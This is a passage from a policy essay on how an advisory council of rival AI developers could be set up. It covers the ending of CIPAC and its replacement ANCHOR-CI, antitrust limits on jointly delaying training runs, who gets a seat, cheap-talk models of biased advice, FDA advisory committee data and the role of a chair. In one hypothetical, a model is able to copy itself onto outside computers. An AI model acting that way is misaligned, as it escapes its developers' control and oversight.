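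A federal officer had much of the control a chair would otherwise have. CIPAC could meet only when this officer or an alternate called and approved the meeting, and a trained official with the power to adjourn attended each one. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, acted as secretariat and kept the agendas and records. DHS expected to provide the equivalent of at least five full-time employees and about $1.1 million a year. This was modest for a body that covered all of the country's critical infrastructure, but CIPAC would have been hard to run without it.

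Although CIPAC was exempt from FACA, its charter reproduced many of the Act's safeguards. The sector councils had to publish their charters and member lists, and a federal agency confirmed each year that their membership was balanced. CIPAC's own charter lasted two years at a time. The main difference was that meetings were normally closed. A council exempt from FACA can therefore still have rules on membership and records, although the department can decide which ones to keep.

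The exemption did not protect CIPAC from abolition. DHS's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2024) records a two-year renewal in September 2024, but Kristi Noem, then the Secretary of Homeland Security, ended the council six months later. CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC)*, an archived web page, links the decision to a presidential order of February 2025 and a termination notice dated 12 March. The charter let the secretary end CIPAC at any time, so she did not need the agreement of the companies or Congress.

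Members said they had lost both information and legal protection. The oil and natural gas sector stopped giving the government its cyber working group's findings until DHS restored the legal protections, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026). Infrastructure operators felt "blindsided", and many lost access to threat intelligence they had come to rely on, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*.

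A former DHS official quoted in CyberScoop's *Sources* said other channels were not enough because a 2015 law on sharing cyber information protected a company only when it spoke to the government one to one. According to the official, CIPAC also protected companies that spoke to many agencies and competitors at once, which allowed chief executives to talk openly. The 2022 charter does not mention liability, however, so any such protection probably came from the exemption combined with other laws that protect sensitive information. A new council should state exactly what its members would be protected from.

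These accounts come largely from people who wanted CIPAC back, and they describe lost meetings and reports rather than attacks that CIPAC would have prevented. The oil and gas example still matters because the companies and officials already knew and worked with each other, and their trust was not enough to keep them sharing information once the legal protection ended.

DHS promised a replacement, but none had appeared by April 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CISA cyber partnerships face ‘standstill’ amid cuts* (2026). On 1 July the department announced the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience–Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). Besides councils for individual sectors and for problems that several sectors share, it adds regional and industry councils. According to a summary in Rural Health Information Hub's *DHS* (2026), the councils will give "group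 advice" to the secretary through the director of CISA. Giving such advice would normally make them subject to FACA, but DHS has exempted ANCHOR-CI from the Act as well.

Companies used to choose their own representatives, but under the new body the director of CISA has the final say. FDD expects this to help the agency assemble people faster, and adds that CISA's industry advisers found in 2022 that some sectors were much more capable than others. The former DHS official also complained that each new council under CIPAC needed its own charter. But HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, by a former CISA official who now runs a non-profit for infrastructure companies, warns that central approval could weaken the independence that made members candid. The notice that created ANCHOR-CI leaves many procedures to later bylaws, so it is too early to know which effect will be stronger.

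### What competitors may discuss

An exemption from FACA does not let competitors make agreements that would otherwise be illegal. CIPAC's charter said its activities remained subject to all applicable laws. For a council of AI developers, the most important of those is the Sherman Act of 1890.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some kinds, such as price fixing and bare agreements to restrict output, as illegal per se, which means they condemn them without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Per se offences can lead to criminal charges, and under either test a customer or competitor who wins a lawsuit can collect three times the damage suffered.

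Competitors may discuss many subjects, provided that each continues to make its own commercial decisions. Two developers can usually compare methods for detecting deception in a model or warn each other of a flaw in a common sandbox. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The risk grows when competitors discuss future prices, release dates or planned spending on computing power. A court may treat an exchange of such plans as evidence of an agreement, even if nobody wrote one down.

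Good intentions are a weak defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition is too dangerous. AI developers would face the same problem if they defended an agreement to limit competition by arguing that a race to build better models was unsafe.

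The presence of officials also gives little protection from competition law. The oil companies in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) claimed that government employees had known about their programme to prop up prices. The Court answered that tacit approval by officials would not have given the companies immunity. Likewise, a White House official could not make an illegal agreement lawful by chairing the meeting and praising the result.

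Companies have firm protection when they petition the government. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s, competitors may jointly ask for a law even if it would reduce competition. The protection covers the request but not private action taken to pressure the government. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), a group of lawyers refused to take new court-appointed cases until the city of Washington paid them more. The Court ruled that the refusal was an illegal boycott, even though its target was a public authority.

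The protection for petitioning government also does not cover efforts to influence a private standards body. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies packed an association's annual meeting with new members to vote down a proposal to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Local governments routinely adopted the association's code as law, but the Court still refused to treat the vote as petitioning. A council that recommended AI standards could face similar antitrust liability if its largest members used it to shut out a rival's method.

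The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly protects joint research from antitrust liability. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the Justice Department and the FTC in time are liable only for actual damages rather than triple damages. But the Act generally excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research. It could cover a laboratory that developers share to test containment methods, but probably not an agreement to limit what each one trains separately.

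Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers the strongest existing protection against antitrust claims. It allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements among companies to meet a threat to national defence, a term that includes the protection of critical infrastructure. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive agreement could not reasonably achieve the purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, and one of its officials chaired the committee. This route therefore does not suit founders who want a council without a leader. It would also be a new use of the law, which governments have mainly used to increase supplies rather than slow production.

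### Six developers consider delaying a training run

Suppose six frontier developers meet with officials after one of them finds that its new model can copy itself to outside computers. Each plans a larger training run within months, and someone suggests waiting. The competition-law risk of the meeting depends on what they do next.

| What the developers do | Likely position under antitrust law |
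|---|---|
| Describe the behaviour and explain how to test for it | Low risk, since each remains free to act as it likes |
| Tell one another when their next runs will start and how large they will be | Risky, because a court could infer an agreement from the exchange |
| Agree that all six will wait three months | High risk of per se illegality, as a restriction of output |
| Jointly ask Congress to require the delay | Protected as petitioning |
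| Jointly stop training until Congress acts | Probably unprotected, as in the trial lawyers' case |
| Pay for joint research on containment and keep their own schedules | Rule of reason, with limited damages if they notify the authorities |
| Delay under an agreement approved under section 708 | A defence is available if they follow the agreement |
| Decide separately to delay, without seeking assurances from the others | Lawful |

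OpenAI took the last course when it paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, according to Holland & Knight.

The six companies might reply that a training run is research rather than output, because nobody buys it. This could persuade a court to examine the agreement's effects instead of condemning it outright. But the runs produce the models that the companies sell, and customers would be worse off if better models arrived later. The terms of the agreement would also matter. Holland & Knight contrast a promise to slow down collectively with one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

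A council can reduce the antitrust risk with simple procedures. An antitrust lawyer could review the agenda and attend the meeting, and developers could give their schedules to officials separately. The officials could then publicly recommend waiting, and each developer could decide for itself. But the stricter these procedures are, the less each developer will learn about whether the others intend to wait.

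### Whether the companies need a waiver

Amodei thinks some coordination will need the government's help, and his September essay mentions "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions", as the law firm Holland & Knight reports. He has in mind limits that could apply to the computing power used in training, the design of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. The firm also considers the existing safe harbours too narrow and recommends that companies involve the government, possibly through new legislation.

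His two options would give different levels of protection. If mediation only means that an official helps the companies reach a deal, *Socony-Vacuum* suggests they would still be exposed to antitrust liability. A waiver written into law would protect them, and so would a law that imposed the limits directly, because the companies would then be obeying a rule rather than making an agreement.

Developers arguably need no waiver for most of a council's work. They can already share warnings, publish test methods, admit outside evaluators and ask for legislation. A court might also accept a narrow safety standard under the rule of reason if the standard had a clear technical basis and left companies free to compete in other ways. Unsure companies could describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. A favourable answer would not stop a state or a customer from suing,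 though, so a cautious lawyer would still want legislation before a client agreed to a shared delay.

Others object to the coordination itself. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes "who writes them" and who gets to take part. His company competes with the laboratories he criticizes, which also gives it reason to notice rules that would hurt smaller firms. A waiver would remove one of the main legal tools smaller firms could use against an agreement written by larger ones.

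Congress could meet much of this objection with a narrow waiver that covers only named safety measures, requires officials to approve each agreement, and expires after a year or two. It could also give smaller developers a right to see and challenge a proposal before it takes effect. These conditions would make the waiver slower to use, a serious drawback if a dangerous model is only weeks away, but a general exemption would be much easier to abuse.

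### Who gets a seat

Developers need seats because they know what their models do before anyone else. Seating only the six largest would make meetings quick, but would also give weight to Gomez's complaint. The council could instead set a technical threshold, such as the computing power used to train a developer's largest model, so that a new competitor would qualify automatically once it reached the threshold. The council would need to update the threshold as methods changed.

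Businesses that use AI have begun to ask for their own say in AI policy. On 19 November 2026, FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines launched America's AI Deployer Council (Mills, 2026, *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI*). In its open letter, the council complains that corporate America has been "left out of the conversation" on AI policy. Despite its name, it is a coalition of companies with a shared policy agenda, so it resembles a trade association more than the advisory councils considered here.

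John Bailey, an adviser to the coalition, says that AI companies have to report incidents to regulators but not to the businesses that use their models, even though those businesses have to manage the risk. If a developer finds that its model leaks passwords, for instance, a bank that has built the model into its payment system needs to know at once. Bailey also worries that an abrupt shutdown for safety reasons could create new dangers in critical systems. The businesses would therefore bring useful knowledge to a council, but they might also resist a shutdown that other members considered necessary.

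In July 2026 the government launched the Gold Eagle initiative, in which AI developers, infrastructure operators and federal agencies share information about software flaws found by AI models and coordinate repairs, according to CNA's *Exclusive-JPMorgan CEO Dimon leads new cross-industry effort to tackle AI risks*. That month JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, also began asking more than 40 companies to join a separate alliance on AI risks to infrastructure. No council could seat every company that uses AI, so a few representatives would have to pass its warnings on to the rest.

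Civil society groups speak for people who neither build AI nor buy it for a business. FACA's rule on balance should help them, but agencies have a lot of discretion in applying it, and courts have disagreed on whether outsiders can enforce it. The committees that advise on American trade policy are a discouraging precedent. According to a letter published by Senator Warren's office, their membership has favoured multinational companies and their trade associations for decades. The letter is advocacy, but its claim is plausible because large companies can pay people to attend meetings and small organisations often cannot. A council that wanted civil society groups to take part regularly might have to cover their costs.

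Independent scientists need a different kind of seat from members who speak for an interest. FACA committees call the latter representatives, and they appoint experts as temporary government employees who must follow federal ethics rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a report on membership, notes that representatives are expected to bring a particular bias. A Google executive would fit as a representative and a university researcher as an expert, provided the researcher did not depend on a developer for money or access to models. These labels at least let readers see whom each member speaks for, though they don't show how far members' interests distort their advice.

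Under CIPAC's 2022 charter, independent experts could supply technical information to a working group but could not lead it or help form its advice. That may have suited a council of infrastructure owners, who understood their own equipment best. In an AI council, the same rule would keep some of the people best able to question a developer's claims about its own model from helping to form the advice.

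Membership can be broader. *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (Department of Homeland Security (DHS), 2024) announced a board with 22 founding members, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Delta Air Lines, the heads of civil rights groups, university researchers and elected officials. The Secretary of Homeland Security chaired it. In January 2025, under the next administration, DHS dismissed the members of all its advisory committees.

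Whoever chooses the members can change the council's advice without amending the rest of the charter. Developers can leave out their critics, and an official can leave out anyone who embarrasses the government. FDD recommends that CISA publish its criteria for ANCHOR-CI, let sectors nominate their own representatives and explain whom it selects. An AI council could adopt the same rules and add fixed terms, so that neither the companies nor the government could remove a member during an awkward inquiry.

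## How much advice from interested members can tell a government

A developer that advises a government on the dangers of its own model knows more about them than officials do, but it usually wants lighter restrictions than they would choose with the same knowledge. Officials can still learn from its advice, though how much depends on how far its interests differ from theirs and whether they can check its claims. Economists have worked out the limits of such learning in theory, and American drug regulation offers long records of committees whose advice the regulator can reject.

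### Why officials can believe only broad claims

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes a game between a sender and a receiver. The sender learns something about the world and sends the receiver a message about it. The receiver, who knows less, then takes an action that affects them both. The message is "cheap talk", meaning that sending it does not directly affect either player's payoff and the receiver cannot verify it.

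In the standard version, the sender learns a number, ω, that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver chooses an action, a, and loses (a − ω)², so the receiver wants the action to equal ω. The sender loses (a − ω − b)² and wants it to equal ω + b. The bias, b, is the gap between the actions the two would choose if both knew ω.

For an AI council, let ω measure how safe a new model is, from 0 (most dangerous) to 1 (safest), and let a be how much freedom officials give the developer to release it. A bias of 1/20 means the developer always wants slightly more freedom than fully informed officials would allow.

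Officials cannot trust an exact score reported by a developer. If they did, a developer whose model scored 0.50 would report 0.55 to get the freedom it wanted. Officials who expected this would subtract 0.05, and the developer would then add 0.10. Broad categories are more stable because a developer that wants to exaggerate has to move up a whole category. That could give it more freedom than it wants if, for instance, it fears being blamed for an accident.

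Suppose one category runs from t₀ to t₁ and the next from t₁ to t₂. Officials respond to each with its midpoint, which is their best estimate. A developer whose model sits exactly at t₁ must find the two responses equally good, so its preferred action lies halfway between them:

t₁ + b = ½ × [(t₀ + t₁)/2 + (t₁ + t₂)/2]

This rearranges to t₂ − t₁ = (t₁ − t₀) + 4b, so each category is 4b longer than the one below it. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the length of the lowest of N categories as (1 − 2N(N − 1)b)/N. That length must be positive, so N categories can exist only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

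With b = 1/20, this expression equals 0.6 for three categories and 1.2 for four. The developer can therefore convey at most three.

| Developer's message | Safety scores it covers | Officials' response |
|---|---|---|
| "Very dangerous" | 0 to 2/15 (0.13) | 0.07 |
| "Risky" | 2/15 to 7/15 (0.13 to 0.47) | 0.30 |
| "Fairly safe" | 7/15 to 1 (0.47 to 1) | 0.73 |

Without advice, the officials' best guess is 0.5 and their average squared error (the variance) is 1/12, or about 0.083. Advice in the three categories reduces the variance to about 0.016. The benefit shrinks quickly as the bias grows. At b = 0.12, the developer can convey only two categories and the variance is 0.035. At b = 1/4 or more, the advice conveys no information.

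These figures are the best case. Officials may also ignore every message, and the developer then has no reason to send an informative one. In their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof of the theorem but confirmed the result with a correct proof.

### What the model implies for developers' advice

The categories get wider toward the safe end of the scale, so officials learn more when a member admits danger than when a member reassures them. In the example, "fairly safe" covers more than half of all possible scores.

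The bias also hurts the developer. Its average loss is the officials' variance plus b², or about 0.018 in the example. If it could commit to telling the truth, its loss would fall to b², or 0.0025. A developer that does not yet know how its next model will turn out therefore has a reason to accept outside checks, though it may regret them after a bad test result.

Nobody appears to have measured b for a frontier developer, and it probably varies by subject. It may be close to zero when a developer warns about a flaw in a common sandbox, since both the company and the government want it fixed. It may well exceed 1/4 when the question is whether to delay a profitable release. If it does, officials would learn nothing from asking.

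A government might learn more by asking members to compare risks, because comparisons can be more credible than claims about a single risk. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2006) point out that cheap talk about a single dimension works only if the adviser's incentive to exaggerate is not too large. A developer that wants all its model's risks to look small may have little reason to lie about whether the model is more dangerous in cyber or biological work, unless one of the two would bring stricter rules.

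Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people conveyed less as interests diverged, but often more than the theory predicts. The researchers also gave the sender's role to eight language models, which mostly reported the true number plus their bias, so a receiver could recover the number by subtracting the bias. Some models could produce the strategic categories once the prompt told them how many to use. A developer's advice to government passes through lawyers and executives who have time to work out what serves the company, so officials should not expect it to be as candid as the experimental subjects were.

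### Asking several developers

In theory, several advisers with the same bias can tell a government more than one can. Suppose two developers both know exactly how safe a model is, both want more freedom, and each report a safety score at the same time. If officials act on the lower score, neither developer gains by raising its own, because the other's would still count, and lowering it would only bring stricter limits. *Quadratic Multi-Dimensional Signaling Games and Affine Equilibria* (2015) summarises earlier work showing that full honesty is possible in this situation.

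The method fails if the developers agree beforehand to raise their scores together, and their common bias gives them a reason to do so. It also requires them to know the same facts, but a developer usually knows much more about its own models than about a rival's. If their estimates differ even slightly, each has a reason to raise its score a little, because a developer's score matters only when it is the lower one. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, requires advice to be robust to many possible beliefs about errors in the advisers' estimates, and finds that several advisers then convey only partial information.

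The best advisers to consult in Lu's model have small and opposite biases. Six developers that all want lighter restrictions are biased in the same direction, so adding a civil society group that wants stricter ones would help. FACA's balance requirement pushes an American council toward such a mix. But critics rarely have access to an unreleased model, so they can dispute a developer's interpretation more easily than its facts. Rival developers have the expertise, and each might like officials to restrict a competitor's model. They may still hold back criticism of one another if each expects its own model to be discussed next.

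### Evidence, tests and reputation

Advisers can prove some of their claims. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes "verifiable disclosure", where an adviser can withhold information but cannot lie, as one of the two main approaches to communication. Officials can then learn from an adviser's silence. If they think poorly of any developer that withholds its test results, the developer with the best results will publish them. Officials will then think worse of those still silent, so the developer with the next-best results will publish too, and this continues until only the one with the worst results stays silent.

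When officials cannot tell whether a developer ran a test, they cannot treat its silence as a sign of bad results, because it may have no results to report. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, by Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, shows that uncertainty about what the other side knows can rule out full truth-telling. A developer could also avoid tests whose results it might have to share. A council could reduce this problem by agreeing on a list of tests that every member runs, with every run reported so that nobody can publish only the most flattering result.

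Independent testing reduces the need to rely on the developer. If a government laboratory can place a model within a range one-fifth as wide as the whole scale, the officials' variance falls to about 0.003, far below the 0.016 they would get from the developer's advice. With b = 1/20, the developer can then add nothing through cheap talk, because the range is too narrow for two categories.

Testers find only the dangers they look for, and the Commerce Department's reviews are voluntary. The evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside companies would see more, but they would depend on the host company for access, and an evaluator who hoped to work there later might come to share its bias.

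Reputation can help when the same people deal with each other for years. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies long relationships in which the two sides can renegotiate instead of carrying out a punishment that hurts them both. In the resulting compromise, the receiver concedes at most half the bias. With b = 1/20, officials would allow the developer at most 0.025 more freedom than they thought right and would get the truth in return, which is much better for them than three vague categories.

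A developer will care less about its reputation if one release could put it permanently ahead of its rivals. Officials also need to learn later whether the advice was true, and to stay long enough to act on what they learn. The Super Intelligence Force is poorly placed to do either because its term is only 120 days. Concern for reputation can even suppress warnings. An expert who wants to look competent may shade a report toward what the audience expects, because a startling claim is easily mistaken for an error. A scientist who sees an unexpected danger in a model might therefore wait for more evidence before reporting it.

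Requiring advisers to declare their interests takes less effort than any of these remedies, but experiments suggest that it has mixed effects. Chung and Harbaugh found that openness about an expert's incentives can improve communication but doesn't guarantee unbiased advice. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments showing that a declared conflict could lower people's trust in advice while increasing the pressure on them to follow it, because they felt obliged to satisfy the adviser's interests. Officials who work closely with developers could feel similar pressure.

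### Drug committees that vote but cannot decide

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, often asks a committee of outside experts for a non-binding vote on a drug. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compares the committees' recommendations with the FDA's final actions for 376 meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015. It uses regression analysis to find which kinds of meeting ended in disagreement.

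*When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan 2019) reports that the FDA departed from its committees' recommendations in 22 percent of cases. The agency was more restrictive than the committee in 62 of those cases and less restrictive in 21. The main exception to its caution was safety measures, such as new warnings or the withdrawal of a drug. The FDA departed from the committee in 13 of 27 such cases, and in 12 of those 13 it did not take a recommended measure within a year. The FDA disagreed more often when the committee itself was divided.

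A later study of votes from 2010 to 2021, *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023), finds somewhat more agreement. The FDA's actions matched 262 of 298 votes, or 88 percent. The FDA more often approved a drug after a negative vote than refused one after a positive vote, which seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues. The main reason is probably the length of the follow-up. One year after the vote, the FDA had declined to approve 88 percent of the new drugs that committees opposed. By November 2022 that share had fallen to 67 percent, because the agency had approved more of them, sometimes on new evidence.

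Both studies reduce a meeting to a yes or a no, and Zhang told Brennan that this misses the hesitation members express when they vote. The format also affects how much a government learns. In the Crawford-Sobel example, an honest adviser who may only say whether a model scores above or below 0.5 leaves a variance of about 0.021, while the slightly biased developer with three categories leaves 0.016. A council that writes down its reasons and doubts could therefore be more useful than one that only votes, even if its members are less impartial.

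### Financial ties and votes

In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) tested whether committee members vote for the companies that pay them. The data cover 1,379 members and 15,739 individual votes at 379 drug meetings from 1997 to 2011. The study estimated how members' odds of voting for the sponsor, the company seeking approval, varied with their declared interests.

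| Member's financial ties | Odds of a vote for the sponsor, relative to members without ties | Chance of such a vote if members without ties split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 times (not statistically significant) | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 times | 60% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 times | 83% |

The last column converts the odds into percentages for illustration. The pattern suggests that the number of ties matters less than whether they all favor the same side. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media, a health-care publisher, that simply counting ties would exclude good advisers along with bad ones.

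The data do not fully separate bias from knowledge. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016), another analysis of the committees, notes that industry ties may go together with expertise. A member who has worked with the sponsor might favour a drug because of the money or because they understand the evidence better.

Biased votes also need not change the result. Peter Lurie and colleagues at Public Citizen, a consumer group, studied 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, they found only a weak link between some conflicts and votes, and concluded that excluding the conflicted members would not have changed the outcomes. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) reports a similar conclusion from later research. These findings are compatible with Pham-Kanter's, since a few members can favor a sponsor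 without changing how the majority votes.

This reassurance may not apply to an AI council. When a drug committee votes, the sponsor may gain at its competitors' expense, so ties to both can offset each other. The same could hold for an expert who consults for several AI laboratories and is judging one laboratory's model. But if the council is considering a rule that would restrict all of them, the expert's clients all want the same answer. Also, the FDA's voting members are mostly outside experts, while a council of developers would give seats to the companies whose products are under discussion, so its members would probably be more biased.

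Members who speak for the public may have conflicts too. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, looked at FDA committee members who were active in advocacy groups that received drug company funding. They note that the agency has paid less attention to these ties than to scientific members' ties. An AI council would need to ask who funds its civil society members.

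### Why agreement does not prove influence

Some of the FDA's 88 percent agreement with its advisory committees would occur even if the agency ignored them, because both favour most new drugs. In the sample of Daval and colleagues, committees supported 71 percent of new drugs, and the FDA had approved about 78 percent by November 2022. If the two had decided independently at those rates, they would still have agreed about 62 percent of the time.

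The remaining agreement has several possible causes. Daval and colleagues suggest that advisers may persuade the FDA or correctly predict what it was already going to do, or that the agency may arrange the committee to favour the decision it wants. The committee and the agency may also agree because they look at the same clinical trials. Eight new drugs went to a committee twice, and in six cases the committee changed its vote from no to yes. The FDA approved all eight after the second meeting, but any new evidence that persuaded the committee could have persuaded the FDA too.

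The FDA also chooses when to ask for advice. The number of drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. In the later years, the agency and its committees seem to have agreed more often on approvals. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* reports only six approvals against a negative vote from 2017 to 2022. The FDA may have become more willing to follow advice, or it may have stopped asking for advice that it expected to reject. In 2021 its vaccine committee declined to endorse a third dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine for the general population, and the FDA authorized the dose a few months later without calling the committee back.

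Disagreements are better evidence of influence, because overruling its advisers can hurt an agency. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's treatment, after its advisers had voted almost unanimously against it, and the decision drew heavy public criticism. The advisers could not stop the approval, but their public vote made it harder to defend. A council that met in private would have less power to do this.

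Officials who want to know whether an AI council is useful could write down their plans before each meeting and compare them with what they do afterwards. Changes to their plans would be a better measure of the council's influence than how often they agreed with it, although other news might explain some of the changes.

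## What a chair does, and what happens without one

A council of rival developers needs someone to do a chair's work of setting the agenda, finding out what each member would accept, and telling outsiders what the council agreed. Several people can share this work, and they need not come from a developer or the government. If the charter assigns these tasks to nobody, the members with the most staff and the best connections will probably take them over, and the other members will have no procedure for replacing them.

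### Three jobs for a chair

Governments guard their power to make decisions, yet they routinely let a chair control how a negotiation runs. In *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, the political scientist Jonas Tallberg (2006) argues that they do this to solve three problems that equals face when they bargain: the agenda becomes unmanageable, parties hide the limits of what they would accept, and no one speaks for the group.

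An agenda can become too long, too thin or unstable, the last even when every member votes sensibly. Suppose three developers must choose their council's first project.

| Developer | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Incident reporting | Common tests | Containment research |
| B | Common tests | Containment research | Incident reporting |
| C | Containment research | Incident reporting | Common tests |

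Reporting beats tests by two votes to one, tests beat research, and research beats reporting. Whatever the council picks, two of the three members would rather have something else. A chair can end the cycle by fixing the order of the votes, but the order also determines the winner. If the council first votes between reporting and tests, reporting wins and then loses to research. If it starts with tests against research, tests win and then lose to reporting.

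Members also hide what they would accept, because admitting it invites the others to ask for more. Suppose one developer insists on ten days to fix a dangerous flaw before it must warn its rivals, though it would accept five. Another demands a warning within two days but would accept seven. Their public positions are eight days apart, and the talks may fail even though any period from five to seven days would suit both. If each tells the chair its real limit in private, the chair can propose six days. Tallberg calls this brokerage.

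The chair's third job is to represent the group. A council of developers would have to deal with Congress, foreign governments and the press, and it could not send all its members to every meeting. When nobody holds this job, someone else speaks for the group, as the White House did when it published its own statement of what the companies had accepted on 3 December.

### How chairs favour themselves

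The powers that make a chair useful also let the chair bias the result. In the warnings example, a chair whose company prefers slow disclosure could propose seven days instead of six, and both sides would accept. The developer that wanted quick warnings would never learn that its rival could have accepted five. Tallberg expects chairs to do this regularly, first helping the parties reach an agreement and then choosing the possible agreement closest to their own preference.

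How much a chair can influence the outcome depends on how the group decides. Under majority voting, a chair can leave out the members who object most. Under consensus, the chair has to stay within the range of outcomes that everyone accepts, which is narrower and harder to find. A chair is therefore less risky in a council that works by consensus than in one that votes, and a good broker is more useful there. This weakens the case for going without a chair in an advisory council, where consensus is the most likely rule.

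Tallberg's article is purely theoretical, but his other work tests the argument on the European Union, whose member governments take turns chairing its meetings. Tallberg (2009) finds that governments used the position to make negotiations more efficient and to influence who gained from them. Blavoukos and Bourantonis, who studied chairs at the United Nations, likewise conclude that a chair can matter a great deal, but only with enough political support, a broad enough mandate and favourable decision rules.

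Other scholars would expect chairs to restrain themselves, because a chair who breaks the norm of impartiality loses the group's trust. This is probably true of a diplomat who will chair many meetings. Their restraint is harder to rely on when a chair's company stands to gain a large sum from one decision and the chair's bias is hard to detect.

An executive from one of the developers could run the meetings but would make a poor broker, even if they didn't favor their own company. Brokering works only if members tell the chair their real limits, and a developer would be very unlikely to tell a rival's chief executive the longest release delay it could accept. Its lawyers would also object on antitrust grounds.

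### The case for having no chair

Supporters of a council without a chair can make three claims, and each is partly right.

Rival AI developers may not accept one another's leadership. Elon Musk of xAI sued OpenAI in 2024, and it is hard to imagine either company letting the other set the council's agenda. This is a reason not to choose a chair from a frontier developer, but it does not rule out a retired judge or a university president.

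Supporters of a council without a chair can also argue that a government chair would look like control. An official such as Clayton belongs to a government that can investigate the other members, so companies might well tell such a chair less. Even without a chair, however, an official who convened the meetings, or the designated federal officer under FACA, would still have power over the council because they would control when it met.

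The last claim, that people speak more openly among equals, may be true where a chair could punish members for being frank. But *Leadership in Groups* (Blinder and Morgan, 2008) cites research suggesting that groups gain when their leader encourages members to give their opinions openly. Without anyone to do that, a junior scientist from a small developer may say nothing while a chief executive talks. Even if members are formally equal, some will have far more computing power, money and access to the president than others.

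Having a chair is by far the more common practice. Tallberg (2002), in *The Power of the Chair in International Bargaining*, writes that a government representative or an international official chairs every negotiation in an international organisation. Blinder and Morgan could not think of a committee of any kind without a leader, and note that even juries have forepersons. Supporters of a leaderless council can answer that founders copy familiar arrangements without checking whether they work, a recognized explanation of why institutions look alike. Even so, the three claims together support only the narrower conclusion that neither a rival nor an official should hold the chair alone.

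### Leaders nobody chose

The classic argument against leaderless groups comes from the American women's liberation movement, where many groups refused on principle to have leaders or formal structure. Jo Freeman (1972), in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, argued that no group can be structureless, because people who meet for any length of time develop some structure, whatever they intend. Friends talk between meetings, arrive already agreed and listen mainly to one another. They become an informal elite, and because the group denies that it has leaders, it has no way to question or remove them. Journalists still want a spokesperson, so they pick someone the group never chose.

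The same could happen in a council of developers. Many senior people in the industry know each other well, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Two or three companies whose staff speak every week could settle most questions before a meeting. A large developer could also offer to write the minutes and the first drafts. The offer would seem generous, but it would give the developer much of a chair's control over the agenda, and smaller companies could not vote it out because it would hold no formal post.

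Freeman did accept that unstructured groups can work, but only if they have a specific task, a small membership of similar people, constant communication, and little enough specialization that members can do one another's work. A few security engineers warning each other about a flaw in a common sandbox would meet most of these conditions, while a council of developers, officials and civil society groups that recommends national policy would meet almost none.

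Freeman also had critics within the movement. Cathy Levine replied in *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (Black Rose, 1974) that Freeman's argument maligned a way of organizing that women had chosen deliberately. Levine has a point that formal posts do not abolish friendships, so a council with a chair can have an inner circle too. Large developers are also less vulnerable than the activists were. Google can ignore an informal leader or leave the council, while a lone volunteer who did the same in a local group might lose her friends. Small developers and public-interest groups would be most like Freeman's outsiders, because they cannot easily get a hearing anywhere else.

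Freeman recommended that groups assign specific tasks by an open procedure, hold the people who do them accountable to the group, spread and rotate the work, and share information widely. She did not want a return to rigid hierarchy, and a council could follow all of this advice without appointing one person as chair.

### Experiments with and without leaders

Economists often study leadership with "weak-link" games, in which the player who does least determines the result for everyone. Safety work can resemble one, because a single developer that ignores a known flaw may cause an accident that damages the whole industry.

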